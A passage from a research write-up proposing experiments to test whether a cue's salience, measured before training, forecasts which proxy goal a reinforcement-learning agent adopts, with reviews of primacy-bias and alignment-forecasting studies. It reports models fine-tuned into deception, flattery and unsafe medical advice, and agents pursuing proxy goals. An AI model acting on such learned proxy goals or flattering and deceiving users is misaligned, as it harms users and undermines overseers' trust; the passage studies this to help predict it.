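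How predictive and salient a cue is in a fixed set of experiences may therefore not determine what an agent trained on that set will do. However, both studies measured the agents' performance, not which of two goals they pursued, and neither used PPO.

### What early experience leaves behind

An agent's data change as it improves, and the early data can have lasting effects. Brown and Young's agents kept preferences from their first goal after training on a second. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found lasting effects even within a single task. They trained an image classifier for 2,500 passes through a set of labelled pictures, but altered the data during the first 1,000. In one version, all the labels were wrong at first and the researchers gradually corrected them. The remaining 1,500 passes used the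 full set with correct labels. Final accuracy was almost normal on the training pictures but considerably lower on new ones.

Igl and colleagues suggest that a network keeps using features it learned early if they are relevant to the later data, even if they are not ideal. To test this, they trained networks first on altered data and then on correct data, and measured how useful the features from the first phase were for the final task. Features that allowed only about 30 per cent accuracy did little harm, but those that allowed about 60 per cent markedly reduced final accuracy on new images.

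A proxy cue resembles the second kind of feature because it is useful most of the time but wrong in some cases. If agents behave like these classifiers, a cue that predicts reward well early in training could keep its influence after the agent has encountered better ones. However, the agent that dropped the coloured signal shows that early cues don't always last, even when they are the right ones.

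Igl and colleagues repeatedly trained a fresh network to imitate a PPO agent's current one, which raised scores in new levels when averaged over six Procgen games. This would probably not remove policy confounding, because the fresh network would learn from the current policy's trajectories, in which the location and the signal already agree.

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an extreme test in which an agent made 100,000 updates on its first 100 data points and did not recover even after almost a million further steps. In a milder experiment, an agent that learned too intensively from its early data performed poorly. A fresh network that started with that agent's stored experience learned quickly, so the fault lay in the old network. Periodically resetting some of the network's layers while keeping the stored experience improved average performance.

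Suau and colleagues suspect that policy confounding is one cause of such failures, because an early random policy also creates correlations. But the agents in these experiments reused old data much more than PPO agents do, so the effect may be weaker in PPO.

A language model's early experience is its pre-training. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, imitated this with pictures of handwritten digits. They pre-trained a network on a set in which some digits were much rarer than others, then rewarded it for naming digits correctly. The more uneven the pre-training set was, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

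Nguyen and colleagues also scored how well the correct answers matched the similarities between pictures in the pre-trained network. The score for the rare digits was lower when the pre-training data were more uneven. Like an MDL ratio, this score can be computed before reinforcement learning begins, and here it indicated what the network would learn slowly. But it concerns how fast a network learns one task, not which of two cues the network will use.

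Language models can also damage their later training data. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay (2025)* reports that after a model overfits to a single early batch, it writes poorer responses, which make further training less efficient.

Larger networks may suffer less from early experience. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained image classifiers first on pictures with random labels and then mostly on the real task. Small networks ended up much less accurate than networks of the same size that had begun with the real task, but in large networks this gap almost vanished. The gap persisted in language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters when the researchers increased the data along with the model size. These results suggest that a network's spare capacity matters more than its size alone. The experiments used supervised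 training, so they are only a rough guide to what to expect from agents.

### Which parts of the comparison with classifiers survive

The classifier findings transfer best when the environment fixes the correlation between the cues, as in the dish and GPT-2 experiments. For such cues, it makes sense to compare salience before training.

Counterexamples also continue to matter, but throughout training, the number the agent encounters depends on its current policy. Exploration, a large replay buffer and the agent's own mistakes can raise that number, while a fixed routine can reduce it to almost zero.

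When a cue's predictivity depends on the agent's policy, a single measurement on a fixed sample may not hold under another policy. In the maze with two paths, a probe trained on a beginner's experience would be unable to predict the right goal from location, while one trained on the experience of an agent that has committed to its paths would predict it perfectly. The compression theory's switching points, such as the 320 examples in the earlier calculation, also no longer apply, because the agent's policy determines which examples come next and they no longer come from one source.

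Agents may tend to use the easier cue even here, since this one came to rely on its current location instead of a past signal. But so far this is only fitted salience, because the only evidence that location is easier to use is that the agent used it.

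## Which experiments would show that salience forecasts a proxy goal?

No one has yet measured the salience of two competing cues, published a forecast and then trained agents to test it. Cruz and colleagues came closest when they probed GPT-2 before its reinforcement learning, but they published no forecast, and their prompts came from a fixed set. No laboratory has run the six-step experiment proposed here. It starts in small mazes, where training takes little compute, and then moves to another game and to a language model.

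### What earlier forecasts achieved

*Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023) was an early public forecasting exercise about the maze agent, a mouse that sometimes took the cheese and sometimes went to the corner. Before publishing any results, TurnTrout asked readers what the mouse would do with cheese outside its training region and which features of the maze would matter. One reader expected the mouse to take cheese within about five squares and otherwise go to the top right.

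The reader's forecast was partly right. Nearby cheese attracted the mouse more, but Peli, who did the research team's statistics, found that the attraction fell smoothly with distance, with no cut-off. The reader had also talked to the team about its results, so the forecast was not fully blind. Nobody could score it, because it was a description in words without probabilities for particular mazes.

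In 2026 several groups made forecasts that can be scored, all about language models. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, collected over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a given failure, such as deception or flattery. Leading language models did poorly when simply asked for a probability. When two cases were compared and the failure had increased in only one, the best model gave that case the higher probability about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

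A more structured method achieved 80 per cent. A language model read the dataset and rated how strongly it encouraged the failure. A logistic regression then combined the ratings with how common the failure was in other training runs and how often the model being trained already showed it. Chen and colleagues tested the method only on datasets not used to fit it and on models stronger than those used to fit it. A similar split would suit a salience forecast, with a simple rule fitted in some environments and tested in others.

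*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of predicting how training a model on one value, such as honesty, would change its adherence to others. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted these changes, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied the values reached 0.45, where the maximum for any measure of this type was 0.89. This favours measuring cues in the network over judging from a description which cue looks easier.

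Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested an idea closer to salience. They trained three models to show one trait at a time and measured the side effects on 23 other traits. They then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast these side effects without seeing any results, giving it a different written hypothesis each time. One hypothesis was that a model learns the simplest feature that fits its training data.

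| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation with side effects of supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other models | 0.71 |
| Average side effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude's forecasts, across all hypotheses | 0.21 to 0.35 |
| The models' forecasts about themselves | 0.24 |

No hypothesis did clearly better than letting Claude forecast without one. The forecast in the second row ignores which trait the researchers trained, yet it beats every forecast by Claude. A forecast based on salience could likewise do much better than chance and still lose to a crude average.

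Hunter and colleagues also trained the models with reinforcement learning, using a judge's score for the trait as the reward. The side effects of supervised training and reinforcement learning correlated at only 0.42, although the models and traits were the same. This is direct evidence that results from supervised training only partly carry over to reinforcement learning. Each combination had one seed, though, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

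### Step 1: measure salience and publish the forecast

Suppose the maze contains a ring and a star, which are always on the same square in ordinary training levels. The experimenters let an untrained agent move at random and record its network's inputs. Each recorded level should contain only one of the objects, because in ordinary levels a probe for the star could succeed by detecting the ring.

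For each object, the experimenters then measure the MDL of a probe on the untrained network and the learning speed, which is the number of labelled examples a fresh copy of the network needs to reach, say, 90 per cent accuracy. Both measurements should use the best next move towards the object as the label, because the actor has to compute that move. A second set of labels, the number of steps to the object, suits the critic.

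A measure of learning speed that takes less compute may be enough. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) predicts which passages a model will memorize partly from how well the model learns them in a single training step. The method also needs the results of one complete fine-tuning run, but the classifier then worked for other model families, sizes and subject areas.

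Turning a measurement into a probability takes a rule. Let r be the star's MDL divided by the ring's, so that a high r means the ring is easier to extract. A simple rule is

odds of choosing the ring over the star = rᵏ,

where k is a single number fitted in pilot environments and then frozen. With k = 0.5, a ratio of 4 gives odds of 2 to 1, or a 67 per cent chance of the ring, and a ratio of 0.25 gives 33 per cent. The rule has no constant term, so swapping the two saliences always reverses the forecast. A fuller version would add a term for predictivity.

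The experimenters publish the forecasts, the measure, the value of k and the criteria for success before training starts. For *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), researchers wrote predictions and decision rules to a file and recorded its timestamp and a hash, a code that changes if anyone edits the file. They note that these records were local. An outside registry would be more convincing, because a laboratory that keeps its own records could store several forecasts and later reveal only the best one.

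*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) also lists every later change to a registered rule that affects a reported number, and every analysis chosen after seeing the data. This record matters for salience because salience can be measured in so many ways. If the laboratory registers both MDL and learning speed, it should score them separately and report both.

Advance predictions can be badly wrong even for familiar systems. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) gives a predicted range for the average success of six language models on each of 12 word tasks. All 12 results were above their ranges. The researchers included capitalizing a word as a task on which they expected almost no success, between 0 and 0.05, but the result was 0.473. Without the written ranges, a reader could easily have assumed that everyone expected these results.

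### Step 2: vary four factors independently

An agent might learn to pursue a salient object for reasons unrelated to its salience, so the training conditions combine two settings of each of four factors.

| Factor | One setting | Other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Vivid ring, faint star | Faint ring, vivid star |
| Predictivity | Objects always lead to reward together | In a small share of levels they are apart, and only the intended one earns reward |
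| Density of reward | Both objects on one square | Intended object in a closed cell; touching the proxy object carries the agent there five steps later |
| Simplicity of actions | Objects and start anywhere in a walled maze | Objects always above and to the right of the start, in an open room |

The closed cell makes the agent succeed at the proxy goal sooner, as with the keys in Keys and Chests, though not more often. Both goals still require the same route and give the same reward.

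In the open room, an agent can earn every reward by moving up and right without looking at either object. If it does, changing the objects' salience should make little difference. If salience has an effect in the maze but not in the room, that would help explain why the CoinRun agent ran past the coin.

A pilot should set the share of levels in which the objects are apart. Based on the experiment with six dish channels, 0.1 to 1 per cent is a sensible starting range. If nearly all agents choose the same object whatever its salience, the condition cannot be used to measure the effect of salience.

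The experimenters also repeat each condition with the other object as the intended one, which doubles the conditions from 16 to 32. This guards against an accidental advantage of rings over stars, such as an outline that stays visible when the game shrinks the image. When the objects always share a square, the swap changes nothing in training, so one group of agents can be used for both versions.

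### Step 3: test each agent on conflicting cues

After training, each agent plays about 1,000 levels in which the ring and the star are in different places. The two objects should be equally far from the start on average, and each should be up and to the right of it equally often. Some levels should have neither object in that direction, to detect agents that follow the constant rule.

To correct for accidental contact, the experimenters make each object invisible in turn and measure how often agents touch it. Let a be the share of levels in which an agent heading for the ring touches the star first, and b the share in which an agent heading for the star touches the ring first. If an agent reaches the ring first in a share q of levels, its corrected preference for the ring is

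w = (q − b)/(1 − a − b).

If both accident rates are 20 per cent, as in the small maze of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, an agent that reaches the ring first in 65 per cent of levels has a corrected preference of 0.45/0.6 = 75 per cent. A value above 100 per cent is a sign that the agent avoids the star, so the experimenters should report it without rounding it down.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose an agent counts as a ring-seeker if its corrected preference for the ring exceeds 50 per cent, and 70 of 100 agents qualify. A forecast of 70 per cent is off by 0.3 for those 70 agents and by 0.7 for the other 30, so it scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25, and "always the ring" scores 0.30.

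No single probability for the whole group can score better than 0.21, because the remaining error comes from differences between seeds. Comparing the forecast share of ring-seekers with the observed share removes most of this error. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* scores its model similarly, against how often each agent chose each object. For choices between two objects, latent policy gradients scored 0.060, while assigning equal probabilities scored 0.127. But that model was fitted to the same agents, so 0.060 measures fit and is not a target for advance forecasts.

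The choice of baseline can make a forecast look much better than it is. The best method of Chen and colleagues had an error score of 0.134, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50 per cent. But only about 22 per cent of their test cases were failures, so always answering 22 per cent would have scored 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.172. The method removes nearly half of the error relative to the first baseline, but only about a fifth relative to the second.

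A salience forecast should have to beat at least these rules:

- always the location, or always the trained direction, where the environment has one;
- always the cue that predicts reward more reliably, and 50 per cent when they tie;
- the average result in the pilot environments;
- the result in the most similar pilot environment.

The last one may be the hardest to beat, because Hunter and colleagues predicted side effects well from the same training on other models.

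### How many agents the experiment needs

The relevant number is how many agents the experimenters train, because 1,000 test levels measure one agent's preference precisely but reveal nothing about the next seed. Suppose half of the agents seek the ring in one condition and 70 per cent do in another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference with a test at the 5 per cent level, the number needed per condition is about

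n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3)/(0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5 per cent level and the 80 per cent chance. The calculation counts each agent as a yes or a no. If most agents have moderate preferences, averaging those preferences requires fewer agents. With a standard deviation of 0.3 between agents, about 35 per condition would be enough.

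The 32 conditions need 2,880 agents, at 90 per condition. If each agent takes 40 minutes to train, as in the simplified maze of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, training them all would take 1,920 hours on one graphics processor, or less than a day on 100. In the original maze, it would take about 115,000 hours on one processor.

Detecting rare behaviour requires far more seeds. If one agent in 500 develops an unusual goal, the chance of missing it in n agents is (1 − 1/500)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent at about n = 1,500. The laboratory could run 1,500 seeds for one or two conditions, each taking about 1,000 processor hours. If no agent in a condition showed the behaviour, the laboratory could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 500.

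More seeds can't make up for too few environments, though. A forecaster who guesses at random which object more agents will pursue in each of 16 new environments has about a 4 per cent chance of getting at least 12 right. With only four environments, the chance of guessing all four correctly is one in 16, however many agents the laboratory trains in each.

The same 100 agents could also help explain why seeds matter if they came from crossing ten sets of initial weights with ten sequences of training levels. If agents with the same initial weights tended to choose the same object, it would be worth probing each network to forecast its agent's choice.

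### Steps 4 and 5: follow the data during training

An agent's routine can make a new cue predictive, as it did when agents in the two-path maze stopped using the coloured signal. The experimenters therefore save copies of each agent at intervals, for example after 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 per cent of training. For each copy, they repeat the MDL measurement, calculate how well each cue predicts reward in the agent's latest episodes, and apply the forecasting rule to the new results.

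An updated forecast is easier to get right than one made before training, so the two need separate scores. The updated forecast should also be compared with a stronger baseline, in which the saved copy is given a conflict test and its preference is assumed not to change.

Behaviour after training can be a very good guide to other behaviour. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, 2026) trained language models to give unsafe medical advice, among other things, and then predicted how often they would give unsafe advice on other subjects. For each new model, they used only how often it misbehaved on the subject it had been trained on. For models left out of the fit, the predictions typically explained 67 per cent of the variation in unsafe advice and 94 per cent in flattery. These predictions require a trained model, which a salience forecast is meant to avoid.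 But if updated salience measures can't beat a test of this kind, there is little reason to collect them during training.

In step 5, a passive learner with different initial weights trains on each agent's recorded data without acting. Because PPO is on-policy, this step needs a second set of agents trained with an off-policy algorithm such as DQN. The passive learners would also take the conflict tests, unlike those in earlier experiments.

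If passive learners choose the same object as the agents that supplied their data more often than two independently trained agents agree with each other, much of the preference comes from the data. If they are competent but choose differently, acting or the initial weights must affect the preference. Passive learners often fail, so the experimenters should also train some on data that includes 10 per cent of the learner's own experience, and report how many learners they excluded for incompetence.

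### Step 6: move to an unseen domain and a language model

A rule that works for rings and stars in one maze may depend on something peculiar to that maze. For the next test, the experimenters keep the measure and k fixed and choose a game with different graphics and actions, such as a platform game. They measure salience in the new game without looking at any trained agent's choices there. Ideally, someone outside the laboratory picks the game after the rule is published.

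For the language model, experimenters can reuse the design of Cruz and colleagues with a larger model and a new set of cues. To make the test harder, they should let the model affect which cues it meets, for example by choosing which document to open next. They should also record how likely each response is before training, so that they can separate the advantage of already being likely from extractability.

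Cost will limit the number of runs. About 20 runs per condition are enough to detect a difference between 30 and 70 per cent, but not between 50 and 70 per cent. Hunter and colleagues completed 240 training and prompting runs with one seed each. The same number of runs would cover 12 conditions with 20 seeds each. Fewer conditions with more seeds would be better here, because the forecast concerns how often a preference arises.

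### Results that would refute the claims

If the more salient of two equally predictive cues shapes the goal, then making the star vivid and the ring faint should move agents from the ring to the star in the walled maze, where the objects always share a square. With 90 agents per condition, the 95 per cent margin on the difference between conditions is about 15 percentage points either way. If the laboratory has registered 20 points as the smallest effect of interest and finds no difference, it has refuted the claim for this environment, provided it first confirmed that the change altered the MDL ratio and the agents therefore received the treatment.

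The claim that salience can outweigh predictivity is harder to refute, because it is only a claim about what is possible. An experiment can still reject it for the range of conditions tested. The experiment would vary the share of levels in which the proxy and the intended object are apart, and find the smallest share at which most agents pursue the intended object. If making the proxy more vivid never raises that share, salience doesn't outweigh predictivity within the tested range.

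The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues implies that a positive result at very small shares would be weak evidence for the claim. Experiments should therefore use shares large enough to noticeably reduce the agent's reward, and agents that can find the intended object when it is alone.

The forecasting claim fails if the frozen rule scores no better than the best baseline in the unseen environments, or if the forecast works only with fitted salience, as in Brown and Young's model. It can fail even if the other two claims are true, because salience might shape goals in every environment while the MDL of an untrained network measures it too poorly to be useful.

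### Cues missing from the list

The main practical obstacle, which comes before step 1, is identifying the cues an agent might use. Researchers can measure only the cues they have thought of, and agents have repeatedly used others, such as a single colour channel or their own location. An accurate MDL ratio for the wrong pair of cues can still fail to forecast the proxy goal.

A long list of candidate cues makes the results harder to interpret and requires more tests. To explain when the mouse took the cheese, Peli tried 11 distances and similar quantities. Six predicted the choice better than always guessing "cheese", but several measured nearly the same thing. For example, the number of steps to the cheese and the straight-line distance to it had a correlation of 0.886. Adding almost any fourth quantity to the best three improved the predictions, but the added quantity's apparent effect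 often reversed direction. In a second batch of 10,000 mazes, leaving out the straight-line distance to the cheese made no difference. The 11 candidate cues also form 55 pairs, and each pair needs a separate conflict test.

Searching for failures can reveal some cues missing from the list. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' regret-based methods can find levels where a proxy goal lowers the agent's reward, even if nobody knows in advance which cue the goal depends on. A laboratory could run this search on pilot agents, inspect the levels with the highest regret, add any new cue to the list and freeze the list before training new agents. The search would still miss a proxy that never lowers the agent's reward in the available levels.

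A simpler check is to remove the listed cues. If an agent still heads for a particular spot in a maze with neither ring nor star, it must be using something else, such as the walls, its starting position or a fixed habit. The experimenters can run this check in the pilot, when they can still extend the list, and again in the final tests to see how much behaviour the list does not cover.

The forecast should also include some probability for "none of these". Suppose it gives 60 per cent to the ring, 30 per cent to the star and 10 per cent to anything else. The Brier score here is the average of the three squared errors. If the agent goes to the ring, the score is (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01)/3 = 0.09. If it follows an unlisted cue, the score is higher, and so worse, at (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.81)/3 = 0.42. A laboratory that regularly overlooks cues would therefore get worse scores, and could use its pilot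 environments to learn how much probability to set aside.

Chen and colleagues face the same problem with failures that nobody has named. They suggest withholding some known failures while fitting the forecaster, then checking whether it can still flag datasets that cause them. In the maze version, one group could hide a third cue in an environment, and another group, unaware of it, could list the cues and make the forecast. Repeating this in a dozen environments would show how often a careful list misses the cue that the agents later use.
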